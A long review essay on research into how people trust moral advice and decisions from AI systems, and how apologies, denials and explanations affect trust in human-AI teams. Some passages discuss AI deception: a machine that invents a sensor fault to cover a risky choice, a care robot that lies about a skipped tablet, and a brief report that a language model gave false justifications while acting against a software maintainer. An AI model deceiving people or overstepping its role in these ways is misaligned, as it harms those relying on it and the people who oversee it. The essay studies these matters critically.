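| People infer trustworthiness | Engineers can build a safe system, but they can't program people to trust it |
| Trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour differ | People follow AI moral advice while rating the adviser as less trustworthy |
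| Trust concerns morality as well as performance | People distrust autonomous weapons largely because they seem less moral than human soldiers |
| Trust depends on the system | In a survey of 48,340 people, respondents trusted AI more in health care than in human resources |
| Trust varies between people and cultures | Average trust ranged from 47 out of 100 in Spain to 80 in Malaysia |
| People trust strategically | People are less likely to call an AI system's unfair decision unjust when they benefit from it |

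Researchers have studied the strategic principle least, but it may be especially important for moral advice. In the second study by Landes and colleagues, selfish advice changed answers by an average of 22 points and altruistic advice by 15, even though people trusted the system less when its advice was selfish. Participants may have welcomed an excuse to be selfish, or they may have had more room to move toward selfishness if most of them started nearer the altruistic end.

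Everett and colleagues want developers to make systems trustworthy instead of trying to make people trust them. They warn that companies can use research on what increases trust to sell systems that don't deserve it, and that a "trustworthy AI" label can replace real safeguards. They offer principles for what researchers should keep separate, but don't explain how to establish that a system deserves moral trust.

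Benk and Sokol doubt that calibrated trust is the right goal for many decisions. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in thick fog as a storm approaches. An AI system correctly tells her that the left path is shorter. She takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. She was right to trust the system about distance, but distance mattered less than her safety in the storm.

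They propose that AI systems help people at three levels: choosing an option, choosing how to decide, and working out which goals and options matter. When the elderly man refuses his tablet, for example, the care robot could recommend telling his daughter or keeping quiet, but it could also suggest asking him again in the morning or finding out whether the tablet makes him feel ill.

Their title overstates their argument. They accept that trust matters and that calibrating it works for well-defined problems. They object to using calibration everywhere, which is fair for disputed moral cases. But they don't give a way to score how well a decision was made, so a hospital choosing between two systems would still need something like the calculations above. They also concede that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's decision a success after her injury, even if she had made it sensibly.

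Wood proposes human handlers who would each know one system as well as a soldier knows a military dog. In his view, familiarity matters more for trust than a technical explanation does. A pet's owner may trust it more than an animal psychologist would, despite knowing less about why animals behave as they do, and people already trust one another without being able to see into each other's minds.

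A handler would begin during the system's training by trying to trick or break it to learn its limits. When the system was in use, she would decide whether to let it act, stop it if she expected unacceptable harm, and be responsible for the result. Afterwards, she would help technicians find out what had gone wrong and have a say in any retraining.

Wood acknowledges that machines differ from dogs, since the same fault can affect many networked machines at once. Handlers may also become too attached to their machines. He cites a bomb disposal soldier who was in tears when he asked a repair shop to fix a robot called "Scooby-Doo", and another who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. Wood suggests that handlers could get to know a particular AI program, which technicians would then install in replaceable machines.

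The proposal makes most sense for a hospital or rescue service that uses a few systems for serious decisions. It would be hard to apply to a chatbot with millions of users. A software update could also suddenly make a handler's experience out of date.

It is also uncertain whether familiarity leads to better decisions. People in the evacuation experiment had seen the robot fail, and people in the second study by Landes and colleagues knew that AdviceAI had given terrible advice, but both groups followed the machine anyway. But they had known the machines for only minutes, while a handler would have months of practice at catching a machine's mistakes. A hospital could test this by giving trained handlers and ordinary staff the same clear-cut cases, some with unsound recommendations, and comparing how many of those recommendations each group accepts.

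## How people react to moral advice and decisions from machines

People may have opinions about whether machines should make moral decisions long before they work with one that does. Psychologists study these opinions by describing the same decision or advice to different people, telling some that it came from a person and others that it came from a machine. People usually prefer the person, but how strongly depends on the machine's role and on the kind of moral reasoning they expect from it.

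### Aversion to machines as moral decision-makers

In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) had participants in the United States and Canada read about either a human or a machine making life-and-death decisions or other serious moral choices. Participants rated, from 1 to 5, how acceptable it was for that decision-maker to have the job. The table gives average ratings from five of the experiments.

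| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to release a prisoner on parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| The same surgery, which succeeds | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| Drone strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

The gap remained when Bigman and Gray told everyone that the decision had turned out well, so an expectation that machines decide badly does not seem to be the only reason for it. A computer that approved a successful operation scored slightly lower than a doctor whose patient died, although these ratings come from separate experiments with slightly different wording.

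Bigman and Gray's explanation is that machines seem to lack a complete mind. They separate agency, the capacity to think and plan, from experience, the capacity to feel. In the parole experiment, participants rated a human committee 3.88 for agency and 3.70 for experience, and a computer 2.73 and 1.20. These perceptions statistically accounted for much of the gap in acceptability between the two.

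The evidence that perceived feeling matters is weaker than the evidence that perceived thinking does. In the successful surgery experiment, only perceived agency helped to explain the gap. Bigman and Gray also gave the computer an expressive voice and had it say it could feel emotions. Its experience rating rose from 1.14 to 1.95, but its acceptability hardly changed (2.43 against 2.29, not significant). They suspect that a machine with feelings also unnerved people. This was a mild test, however, because the computer's experience rating was still far below the 4.03 that people gave the doctor in the successful surgery experiment. A designer could perhaps raise the rating further, but only by persuading people that the machine has feelings nobody has shown it to have.

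People were more willing to involve the machine when it only gave advice. Of 100 people asked who should decide about the surgery, 4 chose the computer, 32 chose the doctor alone, and 64 chose the doctor with the computer's advice.

A higher success rate also helped the computer, but only when people compared it directly with a doctor. When both succeeded 75% of the time, 7% of people chose the computer, compared with 72% when the computer's success rate was 95%. When people rated only one decision-maker, its success rate made no significant difference, even though everyone knew doctors averaged 75%. Publishing only the computer's success rate may therefore do little to change patients' opinions of it.

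### How far the aversion extends

Dong, You and Li (2025) found similar attitudes in China in *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*. In two experiments with 523 participants, people preferred to leave the decision in a driving dilemma to a human driver. They also generally preferred utilitarian decisions to deontological ones, so they could approve of a decision and still not want a machine to make it.

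Some of people's aversion to moral judgements from machines comes from believing that a machine made them, whether or not one did. In *A moral Turing test*, participants read justifications for moral and other choices, guessed whether a person or a language model had written each one, and said whether they agreed with it. They guessed better than chance but were right less than 75% of the time. They agreed less with justifications they believed came from AI, regardless of who or what had written them. Yet they did not prefer the human-written justifications overall, and in particularly difficult moral scenarios they preferred the machine-written ones.

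The belief may not have caused the disagreement. Participants guessed the source themselves, so some may have disliked a justification and then concluded that a machine wrote it. Experiments that assign the source label at random avoid this problem.

People may also become more open to machines after seeing them perform well. Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* reports Wharton School research in which most people would not choose a computer for ethical advice, but attitudes changed once they saw how good its guidance could be. But a good verdict does not always persuade people. *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* describes an experiment in which human and AI evaluators gave opposite verdicts on "justified defection", or refusing to cooperate for a good reason. People preferred the AI verdict in only one condition, when the AI approved of the refusal and the human did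 not.

### The same advice from a person or a machine

The research so far mixes two questions: whether people object to the machine and whether they object to its moral theory. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, separated these questions in four experiments with 2,604 people in the UK.

Study 1, with 1,008 people, used four dilemmas about killing one person to save more. In two of them, the death is the means of saving the others. A man smothers a crying baby so that soldiers won't find people hiding in a cellar, or a driver crashes into a motorcyclist to prevent a fatal pile-up. In the other two, the death is a side effect. Someone diverts poisonous gas from a room with several people into a room with one, or diverts oxygen on a submarine from one unconscious person to a larger group.

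Participants first said what they thought was right. They then read the recommendation of an adviser, whom the researchers described as either a human expert or an AI system. Utilitarian advisers recommended the sacrifice because it would "bring about better consequences overall", while non-utilitarian ones rejected it because "killing people is just wrong". Participants rated four things from 1 to 7:

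- how trustworthy the adviser was,
- how willing they would be to trust it on other issues,
- how much they would blame someone who followed the advice, and
- how far they expected to agree with the adviser in future.

Each participant then saw a dilemma of the other type, with a new adviser who gave the opposite kind of advice.

People trusted AI advisers less than human advisers who gave identical advice, and were less willing to trust them on other issues. They still tended to rate the AI advisers above the middle of the trust scale. People who agreed with a human adviser expected to agree with that adviser again, but agreeing with an AI adviser did not raise this expectation in the same way. Myers and Everett suggest that people are more likely to see good advice as a fluke when it comes from a machine.

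The paper's title oversimplifies its results on moral theory. Across all the dilemmas combined, people did not trust utilitarian advisers significantly less. They trusted these advisers less when the death was a means of saving others and more when it was a side effect, which roughly matched their own views on the sacrifice. In the side-effect dilemmas, 70% favoured the sacrifice and 18% opposed it. In the others, 42% favoured it and 46% opposed it.

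Myers and Everett then adjusted for how much each person agreed with the advice. After this adjustment, people trusted the non-utilitarian adviser more in both kinds of dilemma, although agreement predicted trust much more strongly than the adviser's moral theory did. The adjusted result is useful to psychologists studying what people infer about an adviser's character from its moral theory. Designers may care more about the unadjusted result, because real users' reactions will depend partly on whether they agree with the advice.

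The gap in trust between human and AI advisers was not significantly larger for utilitarian advice. People therefore seem to trust a utilitarian machine less both because it is a machine and because its advice is utilitarian, with no further loss of trust from the combination.

### Harming people and helping strangers

A utilitarian can also upset people without harming anyone, by favouring strangers in greater need over friends and family. In Study 2, with 1,030 people, Myers and Everett kept the baby and motorcyclist dilemmas and added two about this kind of choice. In one, a woman could spend a week building houses for people in need or stay with her lonely mother, who was recovering from an operation. In the other, a man could give money to fight malaria abroad or help buy a guide dog for a child at his son's school.

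People again trusted AI advisers less, and this time they trusted utilitarian advisers less in both kinds of dilemma. Adjusting for agreement removed the difference for helping strangers but not for harming people. This implies that people distrusted the adviser who recommended the malaria charity mainly because they disagreed with the recommendation (67% preferred helping those close by, and 22% the strangers). That conclusion needs checking, because the published table pairs F = 74.49, which would normally be highly significant, with a p-value of 0.861, which is far from significant.

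Other research suggests that the adviser's role matters. Myers and Everett cite a study in which people who favoured impartial help seemed worse friends but better political leaders. In another, with about 23,000 people in 22 countries during the Covid-19 pandemic, leaders gained trust by favouring impartial help and lost it by accepting harm for the greater good. An elderly man may want his care robot to put him first, as a friend would, while the public may want an ambulance dispatch system to treat everyone alike, as a good official would.

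### Why people expect a machine to be utilitarian

Participants in Study 2 also said how surprising they found the advice. Non-utilitarian advice surprised them more when it came from AI, while utilitarian advice surprised them more when it came from a human. The more surprised they were, the less they trusted the adviser.

In Study 3, Myers and Everett reversed the method by showing people patterns of advice and asking which adviser was most likely to be a machine. In the second version, with 377 people, the advice was about whether a man should kill a random colleague or let a bomb kill everyone else in the building. The researchers changed the sex of the person deciding, which should make no moral difference, and then raised the number of people saved from 5 to about 1,000, which might make one.

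| Adviser | A man, saving 5 | A woman, saving 5 | A man, saving 1,000 | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | No | No | No | Highest |
| Responds to numbers | No | No | Yes | Middle |
| Always sacrifices | Yes | Yes | Yes | Middle |
| Erratic | No | Yes | No | Lowest |

Nearly half of participants (48.5%) picked the constant utilitarian, the adviser who always sacrifices, as the most likely AI system, about twice the rate expected from guessing. The adviser who always refuses was the most common choice for a human, at 38%. In an earlier version with 189 people and no constant utilitarian, participants thought the erratic adviser was the most likely machine. People may therefore imagine AI both as a calculator and as a glitchy program, and choose whichever image fits the available options.

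The same expectation may have affected the results of *A moral Turing test*, where participants tended to disagree with reasoning about costs and benefits. The paper suggests that people associate such reasoning with AI.

People also take intelligence as a sign of morality. In pilot experiments for *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), Myers and Everett told 374 people about a fictional system called OmegaAI. Some read that it had identified a promising vaccine, and others that it had produced biological nonsense. The successful system scored higher for trust (4.63 against 3.10 out of 7) and for expected morality (3.65 against 2.72), though people still expected it to be less moral than the average human. Skill at designing vaccines is a good reason for performance trust in that task, but it is almost no evidence of whether the system would keep a patient's secret.

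### Predictability or commitment to others?

A refusal to sacrifice people may win trust because it suggests commitment to others. Someone who won't kill one person to save five seems less likely to abandon a friend when doing so would help more people. Myers and Everett review earlier research in which utilitarians lost less trust if they said the decision had been very difficult, perhaps because the struggle showed that they cared about the victim. People also endorse non-utilitarian answers strategically when they want to appear warm.

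The other explanation is predictability. Someone who follows a rule against killing gives the same answer every time, whereas a utilitarian's answer changes with the facts. In one study, people preferred predictable immoral actors to unpredictable ones. In another, utilitarians seemed less predictable and less moral than deontologists, but the difference disappeared when the researchers made the utilitarians seem more predictable.

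Study 3 suggests that neither predictability nor commitment is enough alone to explain people's trust. The adviser who always sacrifices is as predictable as the one who always refuses, yet people trusted the refuser more. But commitment can't explain why they trusted the erratic adviser least, since it recommended killing in only one case out of three. The erratic adviser's answer also depended on whether a man or a woman was deciding, so people may have penalised it for poor reasoning as well as unpredictability.

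Myers and Everett conclude that people trust consistent advisers more than those who change their answers for good reasons. The table supports this only for the adviser who always refuses. Trust did not differ significantly between the adviser who was always utilitarian and the one who responded to numbers.

In an older experiment, people trusted someone who followed rules whatever the consequences less than someone who focused on respecting others' wishes, even when that meant breaking a moral norm. This suggests that strictly following rules can make someone seem indifferent.

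This evidence comes mainly from judgements about people. Even in Study 3, participants rated trust before they learned that any of the advisers might be AI. Commitment may mean less when people doubt that a machine can care about anyone, which would make predictability the more important of the two, but nobody has yet tested this directly.

### Checking rules instead of making decisions

If people see machines as rigid and unfeeling, they might prefer them for jobs where those qualities help. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, distinguish moral decision-making from moral compliance, which means upholding rules that someone else has chosen. For example, a compliance agent checks whether a supplier uses forced labour but does not decide whether forced labour is wrong.

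In their first three experiments, a company appointed either an AI system or a human executive to check its ethical conduct. Both had the same ethics training and duties, and participants knew that the company had a financial incentive to cheat. The table gives average ratings out of 7 for willingness to buy, except for the bank, where the ratings also include how appropriate the checker seemed.

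| Company | AI system checks | Executive checks |
|---|---|---|
| Athletic shoes | 4.88 | 4.53 |
| Milk | 5.14 | 4.64 |
| T-shirts | 4.86 | 4.48 |
| Bank | 5.24 | 4.21 |

Nyilasy and colleagues think people are less likely to suspect a machine of ulterior motives than a person. In the bank experiment, participants rated the AI system's ulterior motives at 3.02 and the executive's at 4.36. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025), a small study of 55 Colombian students, is consistent with this. Students who trusted people less were more likely to choose AI as a guide, although the students still preferred people for social and moral questions.

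The fourth experiment, with 601 people, tested this explanation directly. The researchers told some participants that the AI system or executive had previously put profit before ethics. If motives explained the preference for AI, this information should have removed it. Willingness to buy fell sharply, but the AI system's lead stayed almost the same (0.30 points with the bad record and 0.32 without it). However, participants still suspected the executive more than the AI system, so the information had not made their motives look equal, and the explanation remains possible but unproven.

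In the fifth experiment, 302 people read about a clothing company that wanted to treat workers fairly. They then used a slider to show whether they thought a human or an AI system would produce more ethical results, from 0 (strong preference for the human) to 100 (strong preference for AI). The average was 46.9 when the job was to enforce existing standards and 34.5 when it was to create them.

Changing the role clearly made AI more acceptable, but not the favourite, since 46.9 is within the margin of error of an even split. The earlier experiments showed each participant only one checker, always next to a company with money to gain, which may have made the executive look worse.

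Participants' reasons differed in the same way. In the compliance role, 35% mentioned that AI has no ulterior motives, compared with 18% in the decision-making role. The share who said moral questions need a human was 33% in the compliance role and 52% in the decision-making role.

For an AI teammate, this favours a design like the independent check on an office agent. Staff may accept a program that stops hospital appointments from being cancelled without consent more readily than one that decides whose appointments matter. But a machine with no motives of its own can still serve those of executives who want to cheat, since they may also choose its rules and decide what data it sees.

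### When people blame machines less, and their users more

As Myers and Everett report, Malle and colleagues found in 2015 that people blamed AI less than a human for a utilitarian decision in a sacrificial dilemma, possibly because they expected AI to decide that way. If so, people should blame AI more than a human for refusing to sacrifice one person for many, because they wouldn't expect AI to refuse.

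In Study 2, Myers and Everett similarly found that, after adjusting for agreement, recommending harm damaged trust in human advisers more than in AI ones. They suggest that an AI adviser could raise uncomfortable options that people would be reluctant to mention. In a rescue team, for example, each member might want amputation raised as an option but hope that someone else will raise it.

In both studies, participants would blame someone more for following moral advice from an AI than for following the same advice from a human. The difference was about the same for utilitarian and non-utilitarian advice. A nurse who takes a robot's advice may therefore be blamed more than one who takes a colleague's, which gives her a reason to ignore the robot even when she thinks it is right.

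Outcomes may also affect judgements of people and machines differently. In the second experiment by Dong and colleagues, where saving others could kill the driver, participants were more likely to lower their rating of a human driver than of an AI driver after learning what happened. They may have held the human more responsible, or the human's rating may just have started higher, leaving more room for it to drop.

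Disobedience may be another exception to the general preference for people over machines in moral decisions. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines* describes work by Michael Laakasuo suggesting that people may find it more acceptable for a robot than for a human to disobey in order to protect a patient's autonomy. The article presents this finding as still needing confirmation.

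### Matching the tone to the seriousness of the case

A designer might hope that a kinder manner makes up for a machine's apparent lack of feeling. Dolan (2026), in *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, describes an experiment that Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao published in *Computers in Human Behavior* as *Not warm or cold, but appropriate*. In the experiment, 447 people in China talked to a chatbot about stress for about six minutes. The chatbot was warm with some of them, using expressions of care and emojis, and formal, logical and efficient with others.

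Participants then read a moral dilemma that either did or did not put lives at risk. The chatbot gave a utilitarian or a deontological answer, and participants rated its trustworthiness, capacity for moral emotion and moral agency (the ability to make deliberate choices and be accountable for them).

When the stakes were low, people tended to find the warm chatbot more trustworthy and more capable of moral emotion than the formal one. When lives were at stake, they attributed more moral agency and more moral emotion to the formal chatbot, particularly if its answer was utilitarian. Warmth alone did not increase perceived moral emotion, nor did formality alone increase perceived moral agency.

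People also attributed slightly more moral emotion to the chatbot when it accepted harm to one person to save others. Zhang suggests that they saw the choice as a sign of concern for the people saved rather than cold calculation. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that sacrificing someone always signals a lack of care.

For the care robot, the results suggest a friendly manner when the man skips a vitamin tablet and a plainer one when he refuses a drug he needs to survive. Each participant met only one style, before the dilemma came up, so the experiment did not test whether a chatbot should abruptly change its manner during an emergency. The participants were also mostly young, urban and well educated.

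### What a designer can infer about each moral theory

Myers and Everett warn against designing a machine solely to win trust, because the advice people welcome is not always good advice. A designer with only that goal should build a machine that never recommends killing anyone and never changes its mind. Trust can also be a poor predictor of influence, since people often follow advice from a machine they trust less. The experiments are more useful for predicting where people will resist a well-founded choice of moral theory.

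A utilitarian design will probably meet the most resistance when it harms one person as a means of helping others. When the harm is a side effect, as when a hospital moves scarce oxygen to a ward with more patients, many people will agree with the decision. Human utilitarians kept more trust by admitting that a decision was difficult. A machine can truthfully report that two options scored almost the same, but it should not pretend to have agonised over them.

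People trust a machine more when it follows deontological rules that forbid direct harm, and deontological rules are easy to present as compliance. A hospital could let its staff and patients decide the rules and have the machine enforce them. The risk is that people trust the machine because it follows its rules strictly, even in a case where the rule leads to disaster.

The ADC formula is harder to classify because it can behave like the adviser whose advice depended on the numbers. Participants trusted that adviser less than the one who always refused, though they agreed with both about equally. A rescue service could publish in advance the chance of success at which its robot would disobey an order, so that people would not be surprised when its verdict changed. An experiment could compare trust in the robot with and without that notice.

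A contractualist design might do well if it respects people's actual wishes, as the person who bent the rules for others did. But that person was human, and a patient might feel much less respected if he learned that a robot had only predicted his answer.

Virtue ethics is the hardest theory to assess from these experiments. People judge character partly from the advice itself, and a warm voice did little on its own to make a machine seem more moral. A designer who wants users to see a care robot as kind and honest would do better to test how it handles a request for secrecy than how it greets them.

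## Unethical acts, explanations and apologies in mixed teams

Someone who works with a machine still has to finish the job with it after it makes a bad decision, unlike someone who only reads about the decision. Some researchers have therefore staged moral failures in teams of people and machines, then tested whether an apology, a denial or an explanation restores trust. Such experiments are rare. Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, reviewed 104 studies of human-AI teams and listed ethics as the first topic of only three.

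### Three missions with an unethical machine

In *Towards Ethical AI* (Schelble, Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 40 teams of two participants and one autonomous machine completed three simulated missions. During each mission, the machine acted ethically or unethically and then offered an apology or a denial.

Participants whose machine teammate acted unethically considered it much less ethical and trusted it less. They also trusted the whole team less, although only one of its three members had misbehaved. Neither apologies nor denials effectively restored trust.

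Whether the machine acted ethically made no significant difference to the team's score. Teams with an unethical machine finished faster, perhaps because some of the unethical acts were shortcuts. Scores and times alone would therefore have given a manager no reason to replace the machine.

The experiment was a hard test for an apology because the unethical machine apologised and then acted unethically again on the next mission, which would make most people doubt a human's apology too. It doesn't show what would happen if a machine apologised and then behaved well. It also can't show whether silence would have been worse, because an apology or a denial followed every act.

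### Did trust recover?

An earlier experiment seems to contradict this result. In *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance* (Schelble, Lancaster and colleagues, 2023), two people and an AI system also went through three missions, and the AI system acted ethically or unethically in each. Unethical acts affected nearly all the measures of trust, which covered how much confidence people had in their teammates, how much they feared them and how closely they monitored them. But by the third mission, trust in the AI system had returned to its level in the first.

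However, that level already followed one unethical act by the AI system, because people rated their trust only after each mission. Suppose people rate an ethical system 6 out of 7 after every mission, and an unethical one 4, then 3, then 4. Trust in the unethical system has returned to its first-mission level but is still two points below trust in the ethical one. With numbers like these, both experiments could be right, because trust can recover from a dip between missions without fully recovering from the misconduct.

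Familiarity may explain why trust rose again. By the third mission, people knew roughly what the AI system would do, and they may have feared it less without thinking any better of its morals. In the 2024 experiment, the apologies and denials may have slowed any recovery by reminding people of the act or by seeming insincere after a second offence. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by measuring trust before the first act and giving some teams no apology or denial.

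In the 2023 experiment, the AI system's conduct had little effect on most ratings of trust in the human partner, but people with an ethical AI system were less fearful, paranoid and sceptical about that partner. Some suspicion of an AI teammate may therefore extend to the people working with it. Trust in either teammate was not significantly related to individual performance. Schelble and colleagues contrast this result with earlier research on AI teammates that failed through incompetence.

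### Distrusted but still useful

*Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming* (Textor, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports two studies. In one, participants read scenarios in which an AI teammate recommended actions that followed or broke ethical principles. Breaking a principle affected both how ethical the AI teammate seemed and how much participants trusted it, but which principle it broke affected only how ethical it seemed.

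How much trust people lose is therefore a poor guide to how serious a violation is. They may treat any violation as a warning about the whole system, or their trust may have depended largely on whether the AI teammate could do its job, which none of the violations gave them reason to doubt.

The other study gives some support to the competence explanation. Participants did a team task with a simulated AI teammate that committed ethical violations and then apologised for them or denied them. In focus groups afterwards, participants thought worse of the AI teammate and trusted it less, but felt they could still trust it to perform tasks. The apologies and denials did not repair the damage.

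These participants separated performance trust from moral trust without prompting from a questionnaire. Similarly, a nurse might stop telling a care robot anything private but still let it count tablets. That is sensible if the robot has only repeated private information, but not if it has been hiding missed doses, because the same fault would make its counts unreliable.

People may also keep obeying a capable machine after it has behaved badly. Kargarnovin and colleagues describe research in which signs of an agent's ability and benevolence predicted whether people complied with its requests, while signs of its integrity predicted this less well. In *Moral Behaviour Alters Impressions of Humans and Ais on Teams*, participants read about mixed teams in chess, esports and poetry, and saw unethical AI systems as more powerful. They only read scenarios, but people who see a machine as powerful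 may be reluctant to overrule it.

### Refusing for a good reason

A machine can also damage trust by doing the right thing, such as when a rescue robot refuses a request because someone else needs help more urgently. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, built this situation into a firefighting game with 38 players. Each player searched a building for fires with a robot, and some fires took both of them to put out.

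Halfway through the game, the player called the robot and it refused to come. The player couldn't see that it was helping someone else leave the building. Half the players got only the message "I'm busy." The robot told the other half that it had to help someone evacuate first. In both versions, it became available again after 30 seconds. The table gives players' average trust during the game, on a scale from 1 to 10.

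| Robot's message | Before the refusal | Just after | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy." | 8.1 | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Gave its reason | 8.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |

The explanation barely reduced the immediate drop in trust, but trust then recovered almost completely. Players who got the explanation also rated the robot's integrity and teamwork higher after the game than before it, while the other players' ratings fell.

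A longer questionnaire, which players completed before and after the game, gave weaker evidence. Average trust fell by 6.4 points without the explanation and 5.8 with it. Webb and colleagues emphasise that only the first drop was statistically significant, but the two drops are almost the same size. The messages also differed in more than whether they gave a reason. "I'm busy" is curt, while the explanation implied that the robot would come later, and it did. A polite refusal that said when the robot would be free, but not why it was busy, would have made a fairer comparison.

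### Admitting a choice or blaming a sensor

Giving a truthful reason can also lower trust. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) sent 44 students on two virtual military missions each. Half followed a soldier and half followed a four-legged robot, and both partners could supposedly detect explosives. On each mission, an explosion went off a few metres ahead without hurting anyone.

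The partner later explained what had gone wrong. On one mission it blamed an error, saying, "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive." On the other it admitted that it had chosen to advise the quickest route because they had to keep moving. Both times it acknowledged that it had exposed the participant to danger. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Quality | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
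|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Both explanations partly restored participants' belief in the partner's ability. Blaming the sensor also restored perceived benevolence and integrity almost to their starting levels. When the partner admitted the choice, perceived integrity stayed low and perceived benevolence fell further. Yet the partner had been pursuing a goal that the participant shared, since the mission's stated aim was to inspect the area as thoroughly and quickly as possible.

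Every participant got an explanation, so some of the recovery may have come from the passage of time. But time alone can't explain why the two explanations had such different effects.

These results create a bad incentive, because a designer who chose explanations only for their effect on trust would end up with a machine that makes excuses. For example, a machine that knowingly risked someone's life to save time would win more trust by inventing a sensor fault. Webb and colleagues report a similar finding by Bai and Chen, whose robot did not follow a person's directions. Trust recovered best when the robot blamed outside circumstances and worst when it admitted a failure of integrity.

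The lower ratings after the honest explanation may also have been correct. Participants had learned that their partner would put speed ahead of their safety, which was useful to know before the next mission. If so, the explanation helped to calibrate their trust even though it did not repair it.

### Good reasons, bad reasons and lies

The firefighting robot and the military partner both admitted to a deliberate choice. The robot had left the player so that it could help someone out of a burning building, while the military partner had put the participant in danger to save time. The reason a machine gives seems to matter, as well as whether it gives one, though the experiments differed in many other ways.

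*An analysis of ethical rationales and their impact* (Sengupta, Flathmann and colleagues, 2025) examined how the ethical reasons AI teammates give affect how moral they seem. A rescue robot that refuses to help one victim could justify this by citing a promise it had made to another victim, or the greater danger that other victim was in. The robot should give the reason that actually determined its decision, even if people prefer the other one. A rescue worker who hears about a promise will expect the robot to keep its promises next time, even when breaking them would save more people.

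Lying is harder to explain away than disobedience. Suppose the care robot tells the daughter that her father took his tablet, then admits that he refused it and asked the robot not to worry her. The motive is kind, but the explanation shows that the robot will lie when it sees a reason to. The daughter must now doubt its earlier reports, and perhaps the explanation too. Kox and colleagues note that explanations can lower trust by revealing what a teammate is unwilling to do, and an admission of lying does this clearly. If the robot had openly refused to discuss the tablet, she would have been less reassured that evening, but she could still have believed what it did tell her.

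### Apologies, denials and promises

Most research on trust repair concerns mistakes, not moral failures. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that an apology with an explanation is among the most effective responses when a robot fails. It cites work by LeMasurier and colleagues in which specific explanations did better than generic acknowledgements. In other research it cites, people trusted a robot more when it tried to fix the problem, even imperfectly, than when it did nothing.

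The effect of an apology also depends on who receives it. In *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* (2022), an apology for mistaken advice helped trust recover among civilians but not among soldiers.

*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reviews experiments in which apologies that accepted blame worked better than denials, and denials sometimes worked worse than no response at all. The evidence is less clear for failures of integrity, where Kox and colleagues cite some studies in which denials worked better and others in which apologies did. Designers don't need to wait for this dispute to be settled, because a machine that denies something it did is lying, so it should deny only false accusations.

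*WSM-Aware HRI* reports that as violations accumulate, apologies, explanations and promises become less effective at restoring belief in a robot's ability and integrity. Trust also drops more sharply when a robot breaks a promise than when it fails again after a simpler response.

Webb and colleagues describe an experiment by Esterwood and Robert that tested a robot's apologies, denials, promises and explanations over several violations of trust. None fully repaired trust in the robot's integrity. Webb and colleagues suggest that people may not have had enough time to regain trust before the next violation. The same could be true of the three missions in Schelble and colleagues' 2024 experiment.

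### Pilots as parents

Lopez, Textor and colleagues (2023), in *The complex relationship of AI ethics and trust in human–AI teaming*, interviewed 14 US Air Force pilots about autonomous teammates. The pilots saw themselves as parents to a machine that was still developing. They would feel responsible for its behaviour, and an unethical act at this stage might not reduce their trust, though it probably would once they thought the machine had matured.

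The sense of responsibility is useful because, as with Wood's handlers, it means a person answers for what the machine does. The forgiveness is riskier because children usually grow out of their mistakes, but software can keep the same fault through many versions or acquire a new one in an update. A pilot who excuses an early violation as immaturity may be ignoring the best available evidence of how the machine will behave later.

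Before trusting a mature machine again, the pilots would want to understand how it had processed the situation, though they worried they might not be able to. They would also expect some sign that it was improving or planned to improve. Actual improvement is the more valuable sign because a pilot can test for it by putting the machine through the same situation again, whereas a plan has to be taken on trust.

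### The person behind the machine

The AI system in the 2023 experiment was a person working with the researchers. An experimenter in the next room controlled Kox and colleagues' robot, which participants believed was acting on its own. This approach, called the Wizard of Oz method, lets researchers show every team the same misconduct at the same moment, which they couldn't rely on a real AI system to produce. People's reactions can still be genuine as long as they believe the AI is real.

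The method is less informative about explanations from real machines. Kox and colleagues wrote both the failure and the reason for it, so nothing in the story could contradict the explanation. A language model can produce a plausible reason that doesn't justify what it did, as Claude Mythos 5 often did when it continued to act against a real software maintainer. These experiments therefore show how people respond to an explanation they have little reason to doubt, but not whether they can recognise a false one.

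The participants also couldn't reply to their military partner. If an office agent cancels someone's appointment, however, they can ask the agent why, then ask whether it knew what the appointment was for. The agent's answers might reassure them or expose a contradiction.

A scripted machine has no underlying fault to correct, so these experiments mainly test what a machine should say. Researchers could script a machine that apologises and then behaves well, but they would need a real system to find out whether a correction still works in a situation its designers hadn't foreseen.

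Scripts also make comparisons between people and machines less informative. Kox and colleagues found no difference in how participants responded to the soldier and the robot, but an experimenter controlled both characters and both gave the same explanations. Participants rated the soldier only 2.7 out of 5 for human-likeness, compared with 2.2 for the robot. With 22 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest difference.

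The firefighting robot followed a pre-programmed route, so that experiment didn't have this problem. But players needed the robot to put out some fires whether they trusted it or not, and the game lasted about 20 minutes. Kargarnovin and colleagues call for more studies that follow teams over time in real settings. Such studies could show whether people forgive a machine after weeks of good conduct or just stop thinking about what it did.

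### What to do after a moral failure

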